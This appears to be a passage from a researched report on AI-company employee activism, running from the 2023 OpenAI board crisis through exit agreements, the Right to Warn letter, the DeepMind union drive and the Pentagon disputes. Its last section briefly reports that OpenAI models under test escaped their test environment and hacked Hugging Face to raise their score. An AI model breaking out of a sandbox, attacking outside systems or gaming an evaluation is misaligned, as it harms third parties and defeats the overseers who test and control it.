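That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

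Investors and executives spent Sunday pressing the board to bring Altman back. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as another interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit.

The employees' letter came out on Monday. Signatories said they might leave for Microsoft "imminently" unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman, and that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, according to City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. They also wanted Brockman back and Bret Taylor and Will Hurd appointed as independent directors, Mobile World Live reported. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public. The count passed 650 before noon and 700 by early afternoon, according to McKay's running updates in *OpenAI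 Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. By the end of the day, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Sutskever was among the signatories, three days after voting to fire Altman. He said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's decision. The other three directors did not agree to bring Altman back until late on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him on the new board.

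### What the board knew

Employees saw almost none of the board's evidence. More has come out since, largely because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman for abandoning its charitable mission.

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing message because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

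Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in the memo. Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Fortune (2025) cites reporting by the journalist Karen Hao that Murati told staff in 2023 she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. Murati stands by what she told the board.

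In a May 2024 interview, Toner said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. In testimony played at the 2026 trial, she said no single event had caused the firing. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the directors were concerned about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

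The directors' case also had weaknesses. Sutskever admitted that he had accepted several of Murati's claims without checking them with the people involved. One was that Altman had misreported a company lawyer's view on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review. Sutskever said he did not know whether the review had taken place. He also called the board's process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

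Altman denied at the trial that he was dishonest. A law firm hired by the new board had already investigated the firing, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced that he would stay as chief executive. It published only a short summary of the investigation. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

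The directors' main complaint was that they could not trust what Altman told them, so the crisis was not simply a vote on safety. The complaint still bears on safety, because a board that gets unreliable information cannot judge whether the company is taking too much risk. Contemporary reports also quoted anonymous sources who said that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI.

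### Why employees signed

In the letter, which Money Central quoted from a Wired report, the employees accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission by the way it removed Altman and Brockman, and called the directors incompetent to oversee the company. The board had given staff little reason to think otherwise. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled her saying this even more directly. Her answer made sense given the board's duty to humanity, but it was hard to hear for people who had spent years building the company.

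Employees also stood to lose a lot of money. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at nearly $90 billion. Thrive put the deal on hold after the firing and indicated that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. On a TWiT podcast, Hagey, who wrote a book about Altman, said employees were expecting "millions of dollars each" and believed their equity would be worthless without him. This is good evidence that employees had a strong incentive to sign, but it does not show how many signed because of it. Sutskever, who also held equity, testified that he was not worried about losing it. He said he signed to stop the company from being destroyed.

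Some employees who hesitated got calls and messages from colleagues pleading with them to sign. Refusing would also have made them stand out, since nearly everyone else had signed. The 747 signatures probably overstate how many people firmly supported Altman or would have gone to Microsoft.

Murati's role made the board's position much worse. According to a passage from Hagey's book quoted by Reece (2025), the directors had counted on her to calm employees and felt unable to reveal that she had given them some of their most detailed evidence. But she joined the employees' revolt. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

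### Why the threat succeeded

No group of AI employees had ever put so much pressure on a company. The walkout of 20,000 people at Google had not won them a seat on the board, but 747 people at OpenAI forced out most of the directors in about two days by threatening to leave, without having to stop work. Their threat was credible in Hirschman's sense because OpenAI would have had little left to run without them, and because Microsoft's offer meant they could leave without losing their income or their research.

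The employees also had the support of Microsoft, other investors and most of the executives, who wanted Altman back. They were asking to return to the way things had been the week before, which would protect the company's growth and their own shares. Employees who want a company to slow down would probably find the same investors and executives against them, and might have to give up some of their own wealth. The November letter is strong evidence that AI staff can force a company to change course, but much weaker evidence that they could force it to be more cautious.

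It also showed that the OpenAI directors' legal authority to put the mission ahead of the business was not enough to sustain a decision that nearly every employee opposed. Any board that wants to restrain a popular chief executive on safety grounds will probably need to convince the staff, which is difficult if its best evidence comes from people it has to protect.

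## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

Many of the OpenAI employees who brought Altman back in November 2023 had shares to protect. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* revealed that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week. Less than two weeks later, 13 current and former AI company employees published the Right to Warn letter, which asked the whole industry to let staff speak openly about the risks of AI.

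### What departing employees had to sign

Under the founding documents of the holding company for OpenAI's staff equity, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release or lose their vested shares. Employees usually think of vested shares as their own, like salary they have already received. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's came with a non-disclosure agreement and a non-disparagement agreement that lasted for life. In return, people got only the equity they had already earned.

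Many technology companies make former staff keep secrets, but the non-disparagement promise in OpenAI's exit agreements would also have stopped people from criticising the company, even on the basis of facts that were already public (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

Former employees could not acknowledge that the non-disclosure agreement existed without breaking it. They therefore could not warn colleagues still at the company or discuss it with others who had left, and each had to deal with OpenAI's lawyers alone.

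In at least two cases, OpenAI also gave departing employees only seven days to sign, although its exit letter allowed 60. When one of them asked for another week to review the papers, the company insisted on the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks, and the company told them that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

One former employee turned down the first agreement and found a lawyer. OpenAI then threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff could sell their shares. He would still own the shares but might have no way to sell them for years. The holding company's documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part in these sales and let it reduce to zero the equity of anyone it dismissed.

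Most departing employees signed the exit agreements. OpenAI has always maintained that it never took back anyone's vested equity, which may well be true, since it had no need to carry out the threat against people who complied. In Hirschman's terms, the company let people exit on condition that they gave up their voice. Former employees who shared the directors' doubts about Altman could not safely have said so during the 2023 board crisis.

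### Kokotajlo, Sutskever and Leike

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later, writing that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which put equity worth about $2 million at risk, according to TIME. Kokotajlo estimated that this equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

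Because he had refused to sign, he could criticise the company and confirm publicly that employees who left without signing faced a penalty, which almost nobody outside OpenAI had known. He still could not publish everything he knew, because he was bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, also resigned. OpenAI had set up the team the year before to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and had promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". A few days later he gave his reasons in a series of posts, which readers collected in the forum thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, and that safety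 had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team that week and moved some of its members elsewhere in the company, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Altman said he was sad to see Leike go and that OpenAI had more to do.

Sutskever left on friendly terms. Only months earlier he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying, but he now said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Once Piper had described the exit agreement, outsiders could not tell whether a departing employee's warm farewell was sincere or meant to protect their shares.

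More safety researchers left over the summer. Fortune (2024) named eight, including the co-founder John Schulman, and Kokotajlo told the magazine that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had left. A loss on that scale is hard to explain as ordinary turnover, though people change jobs for many reasons and Kokotajlo was by then a prominent critic of the company.

### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

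Piper's story appeared on 17 May. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this to be a change of policy. The next day Altman apologised for the provision, said he had not known about it, and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI.

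Further documents leaked on 22 May made this harder to believe. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that senior executives had signed the restrictive agreements. Altman's own signature was on the holding company's founding documents, dated April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed an exit letter that stated the threat plainly. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew, since chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. The executives who signed the exit papers are much less likely to have missed their purpose.

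Altman and other executives faced questions about the contract at a staff meeting the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed the contract, so Kokotajlo would keep the shares he had expected to lose. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

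OpenAI released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Senior people are probably more likely to negotiate a mutual promise, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew the most. OpenAI also said that former employees had always been able to sell their shares at the same price wherever they worked, and that it expected this to continue, but it did not promise that its critics would be able to sell.

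OpenAI still backed down quickly and fairly completely, without staff having to threaten a walkout. It gave up little by dropping the clause. Current employees also had a personal reason to object, since they would all be given the same exit agreement when they left.

### The Right to Warn letter

The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, were mostly from OpenAI.

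| Company | Current employees | Former employees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4, all anonymous | 5 named (Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler) and 2 anonymous |
| Google DeepMind | 1 named (Neel Nanda, formerly of Anthropic) | 1 named (Ramana Kumar) |

Nanda was the only person to sign by name while working for a frontier AI company. No current Anthropic employee signed, and nobody from Meta did. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

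The signatories wrote that AI could do great harm, including causing human extinction, and that companies and governments had acknowledged this. They argued that the companies knew much more than outsiders about what their systems could do and how well the safeguards worked. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, no duty to share it with the public, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Current and former employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, they said, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns with anyone except the company.

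The signatories argued that existing whistleblower law was little help because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. Frances Haugen could present her concerns about Facebook as a securities matter, but an AI researcher who thought a model might be dangerous might have no breach of the law to report.

The letter called on AI companies to accept four principles:

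1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise these concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
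4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the problem have failed.

OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle two weeks earlier. The last principle is by far the most demanding, because it would let employees break confidentiality in some circumstances and keep their jobs.

### The companies' answers and the objection over secrets

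OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". She made no commitments on OpenAI's behalf and did not say whether people could take the debate outside the company. Verma and Tiku report in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers* that Anthropic and Google did not immediately reply.

The main objection to the letter is that disclosure could give away trade secrets or weaken security. To show that a model is dangerous, an employee may have to describe how it works or how to get around its safeguards, and competitors or criminals could use that information.

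The signatories had tried to meet this objection. They accepted that staff should protect intellectual property when they speak in public and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also agreed that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it first, but they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public until then. A company worried about leaks could therefore make them less likely by setting up a channel that people trusted.

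The weak point in this compromise is that the signatories did not specify who would judge whether a process was adequate or had failed, and an employee and a company would often disagree. An employee might also misjudge what is safe to publish, and a company cannot make a secret confidential again once it is published. These are good reasons to involve an independent body, as the second principle does, so that someone other than the employer or the worried employee can look at the evidence before it becomes public.

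The letter did not describe a single incident, so it was fair for some readers to ask what the signatories had seen, as Platformer did in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo told The New York Times, in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, that OpenAI was racing recklessly to build AGI first, but outsiders could not check this judgement. The signatories could reply that they were asking for permission to give specifics. That explains why the letter was vague, but the public still had little evidence beyond the signatories' word and their willingness to take a risk.

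### The complaint to the securities regulator

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the SEC, the US markets regulator, and followed it on 1 July 2024 with a seven-page letter to the agency's chair. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have penalised staff who took concerns to federal regulators. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) first reported the letter.

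The SEC has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. The whistleblowers therefore only had to show that OpenAI's contracts could keep people from talking to the government, not that its technology was dangerous or that it had broken any rule about AI safety. This got around the gap in the law that the Right to Warn signatories had described. But even a complete victory would not have required OpenAI to do anything differently with its models.

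Neither OpenAI nor the SEC immediately commented, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who has worked on whistleblower protection for years, obtained the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and how many SEC investigations it had faced. He also asked how many employees since 2023 had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had let them.

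He also cited a Washington Post report in which employees said that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o, a new model, to meet a May launch date. This illustrates the problem that the Right to Warn letter described. If the employees were right, OpenAI had rushed largely voluntary tests, which was probably legal, so whistleblower law might not have protected someone who reported it.

### The employee letter on SB 1047

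By September, the California legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models and protected employees who spoke up about the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom had yet to sign or veto it. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying it would slow innovation, and former employees accused Altman of calling for regulation in general and then opposing a specific bill.

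On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, including wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. The signatories included Leike, Hinton and the head of legal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

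Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories supporting the bill, including the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. It cited a San Francisco Standard report that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Only five current employees, four of them anonymous, had signed the Right to Warn letter three months earlier. The increase suggests that more staff were willing to take a public position, though the two are not directly comparable, since it is probably easier to support a bill that has already passed both chambers than to accuse one's own industry of silencing people.

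Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors called the decision a setback for responsible AI development and promised to keep working on legislation. The staff who had appealed to Newsom could offer him expertise, but being hard to replace gave them no leverage over him, because he did not depend on their work. Their employers were also lobbying him. San Francisco's mayor, the US Chamber of Commerce and Nancy Pelosi, one of the state's most powerful Democrats, had all opposed the bill.

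### How far companies have adopted the four principles

OpenAI is the easiest company to check against the letter's requests because it has published its whistleblowing policy. It was the first frontier AI company to do so, in October 2024, and it replaced the three-page original with a 13-page version in January 2026. Its May 2024 promises on non-disparagement meet most of what the letter asked for, but they make an exception for mutual agreements.

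OpenAI has partly met the signatories' request for anonymous reporting. It opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, before Piper's story appeared. Under its newer policy, OpenAI (2026) promises not to identify people who use the line and lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company first. Those authorities include California's attorney general, under a state law passed since the SB 1047 veto. However, OpenAI's own compliance team runs the line and decides whether to pass a safety concern to senior leaders or a board committee. The signatories had wanted a process that employees could verify was anonymous and that led directly to the board and to an independent organisation.

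The policy encourages open criticism inside the company much more than outside it. OpenAI promises to protect good-faith debate among staff, but the outside bodies it lists are all governmental, and it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. It has therefore not accepted the letter's last principle, on publishing confidential information once other processes have failed. Staff in the European Union have more protection, because EU law can cover public disclosure when an earlier report led to no proper action or when the danger is imminent. But the EU rules apply only to suspected breaches of EU law, the same kind of limitation that the signatories complained about in 2024.

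Anthropic has made less of its policy public. It told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a whistleblowing policy and planned to share more of it, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The policy covered retaliation and external reporting, and staff had three main channels for raising safety concerns. Anthropic has since published a policy on reporting breaches of its responsible scaling policy. The published policy is useful but narrower than what the signatories wanted, because a researcher may think a model is dangerous even when the company has followed its own rules.

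Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). xAI had confirmed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that it had one. An unpublished policy may be good, but prospective employees cannot read it before taking the job. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

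A published policy may also protect people less than it appears to. AIWI found that the new version of OpenAI's policy at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but that it was unclear whether staff could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court. American employment contracts usually let a company dismiss people at will. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the main anti-retaliation provisions for securities whistleblowers do not cover people who report only inside their company. An employee who goes to the company first, as the Right to Warn signatories were prepared to do, may therefore have less legal protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

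## Letters and a union drive over military uses of AI, 2024 to 2026

Staff at Google DeepMind were objecting to Google's existing sales of AI to armed forces while the Right to Warn signatories were asking for the freedom to talk about future dangers. The DeepMind staff began with a letter in May 2024, and by late 2026 they were preparing for a ballot on union recognition. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 employees of the rival companies Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, roughly eight times as many as had signed the employee statement on SB 1047.

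### The 2024 letter inside Google DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the London lab's leaders got Google to promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. They also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern its use, but the board met only once, and Google soon replaced it with the AI principles it wrote after Project Maven. DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy in 2021 and failed. TIME reported that by 2024 Google was selling DeepMind's technology to governments and militaries as part of its cloud services, and that its customers included Israel's defence ministry.

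Nearly 200 people, about 5% of DeepMind's staff, signed the letter, dated 16 May 2024. They wrote that any involvement with militaries or weapons makers went against DeepMind's mission and Google's principles. They said the letter was not about any particular conflict, though it linked to reports on Project Nimbus and on Israel's alleged use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza. They wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a body to keep such users out in future.

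Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME saw, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's terms of service were legally binding on its customers. Her answer did not fully address the signatories' concern, which was how customers used technology that DeepMind had designed for other purposes. Several Google workers had told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of how governments used its cloud services, so it might be unable to tell whether a customer was breaking the terms.

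Google also said that Nimbus was not aimed at sensitive or classified military work. One signatory called this statement "so specifically unspecific" that staff learned nothing from it. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter. The signatories had written that they believed DeepMind's leaders shared their concerns. Even if they did, those leaders may no longer have controlled the contracts. One employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

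### The union drive

Google gave the campaign a new grievance in February 2025 by removing the weapons pledge from its principles. By April, about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), according to Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times report. The CWU and another large union, Unite, had already launched a campaign to represent Google's British workforce after the layoffs of 2023. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists grievances about reorganisations, pay and disciplinary procedures, but does not mention military work.

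In May 2026 the CWU's members at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, which would commit the company to negotiating with the unions as representatives of a whole group of staff. The union announced that 98% were in favour, but only people who had already joined the CWU could vote, and CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives neither the turnout nor the number of votes. The result is therefore poor evidence of the views of the thousand or so employees the unions hoped to represent.

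Fortune (2026) reported that the organisers wanted to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. They also demanded an independent ethics body and a right for employees to refuse projects on moral grounds. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, they hoped to make DeepMind the world's first unionised frontier lab, and threatened "research strikes" if management did not respond.

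On 19 May DeepMind's management turned down the request but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). If the talks failed, the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can impose recognition.

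The talks failed. On 12 November the CWU and Unite asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would bind the company, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had passed the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees both for and against a union.

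The ballot had not taken place by the start of December. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, a sympathetic account based on interviews with two anonymous organisers, Steinhorn (2026) expected it soon and said it would cover 1,200 staff. It required only a simple majority of those voting, but the organisers hoped more than half of the office would take part.

### What recognition would give them

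Google argues that a recognised union could bargain over things like hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts. In May, a spokesperson had already described the request Google was declining as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Google is probably right about the law, because when the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the employer has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to go further. Unite's own petition for the earlier Google campaign described recognition in the same terms.

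The unions could therefore win the ballot and have no legal right to discuss the Pentagon or Israel. They would still have an organisation that management could not ignore, and could raise ethical demands alongside the ordinary ones. British law broadly protects strikes only over employment matters, which include working conditions and the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse a project would fit that definition much more easily than a strike to make Google cancel a contract, so the demand for moral refusal may be the unions' most useful.

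The organisers are counting on the scarcity of researchers, and told Steinhorn that they wanted to unionise before companies could claim that automation had made them replaceable. But researchers' scarcity helps a union only if enough of them will stop work, and the organisers have not yet had to test whether they would.

### Resignations and a lifetime ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on routing power through electrical grids, supported the union. She learned about Project Nimbus in 2024, when Google dismissed American employees for protesting against it, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. In February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside the London office. When Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. She resigned in October, having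 concluded that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike that year.

Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said he had raised it formally with the company in September and nothing had changed. Other British staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same wording. The clause resembled one that OpenAI had dropped from its exit agreements two years earlier, but DeepMind's researchers had agreed to theirs while still employed.

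British law already voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but this protection covers only certain kinds of wrongdoing and danger. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban and thought it was meant to intimidate people. On 30 October, nine days after the BBC interview, an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who left. Google then removed the lifelong part from new employees' contracts but not from existing ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* (2026). By December, Steinhorn reported, Google was considering changing the existing contracts too.

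Google could drop the clause without losing a customer. Bad publicity over it won more from the company in less than two weeks than letters and meetings about military contracts had in two years.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The largest employee protest over military AI in these years began with a dispute between the Pentagon and another company, Anthropic. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military but refused to let it use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and kill people without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for any lawful purpose, and its officials thought such limits gave a private company too much influence over government work. By late February 2026 the talks were close to collapse. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with the AI companies, publicly called Dario Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex", according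 to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

When the talks broke down, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The open letter by Google and OpenAI staff appeared on 26 February, before the talks broke down. The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was negotiating with their employers to get what Anthropic had refused. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They argued that this could work only while staff at each company did not know where the others stood. They asked the leaders of both companies to put aside their differences and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance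 or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight".

The Decoder's early count was about 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. The total was above 330 within a day of publication and close to 900 by 10 March, Fortune (2026) reported. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at nearly 1,000. Some people, including senior researchers, signed anonymously, so outsiders had to rely on the organisers for part of the count. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the organisers did not work for either company.

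More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking him to adopt Anthropic's limits for Google's Gemini models. Dean had already spoken in support of Anthropic's position. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that a group of worker organisations also wrote to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and linked the dispute to the companies' contracts with US immigration agencies.

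Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to side with his staff for about a day, saying that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. But he was already negotiating with the Pentagon, and he announced a deal within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site relaying a report in The Atlantic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics work at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

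Google announced its classified deal in April, allowing the Pentagon to use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose, and stood by the deal despite the staff letter opposing it. Google said it still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Outsiders cannot judge such assurances without the full contracts. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in July that the full text was not available, and that even terms that appear to prohibit these uses can leave the Pentagon considerable leeway.

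The letter therefore failed in its main aim. By May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had made similar agreements, and Anthropic was the only leading lab to have refused. Staff at Google and OpenAI now knew that many of their counterparts agreed with them, but executives decided which contracts to sign, and they had just watched the government punish Anthropic for refusing. Unlike OpenAI's employees in November 2023, the signatories had not threatened to leave, and they had no investor like Microsoft offering them jobs if they did.

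Employees at Anthropic may have had more influence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that researchers there complicated the company's later efforts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. Staff were holding management to limits it had already defended in public.

### The court brief

On 9 March, a few hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, filed an amicus brief supporting the company. Such briefs let people outside a lawsuit give the court their views. The employees signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness", according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*.

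Staff rarely go to court on behalf of a competitor, but the brief required much less of their employers than the open letter did. Google and OpenAI would not have had to give up a contract if Anthropic won, and a ruling against the Pentagon might have protected them from similar treatment. Anthropic was still challenging the designation in court in May.

### How far these campaigns were about catastrophic risk

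These campaigns were almost entirely about surveillance, weapons and the conduct of particular governments. With an autonomous weapon, no human makes the decision to kill, so the subject overlaps somewhat with fears about losing control of AI. But an army chooses to use such a weapon, while researchers who warn of catastrophe mostly worry about systems that escape human control against everyone's wishes. Liguori made this distinction when she told Democracy Now! that the danger lay in "a specific human choice". She thought that talk of rogue models let company leaders avoid responsibility for decisions they were already making.

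Some of the organisers' demands would be just as useful to someone worried about extinction. A right to refuse work on moral grounds could allow a researcher to refuse to train a model they thought too dangerous, and an independent ethics body could review both that model and military contracts. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the industry seemed more concerned about existential risk than about war departments, and that this concern might be enough to start their own union movement.

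There is no public evidence that the organisers or channels behind the February letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", were also behind the July 2026 statement on pacing. Curi mentions the statement together with the letters about government disputes, and Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* sets it beside "We Will Not Be Divided", but neither names anyone who worked on both. Many Google and OpenAI employees signed each one, so some people probably signed both. The February letter may also have made the July statement easier to sign, by showing staff that hundreds of people at a rival company would sign the same text, but no signatory has publicly given that as a reason.

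## The Pacing the Frontier statement, July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to get a better score on the test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

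A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development in case they are ever needed, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Some of the companies' leaders also signed, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

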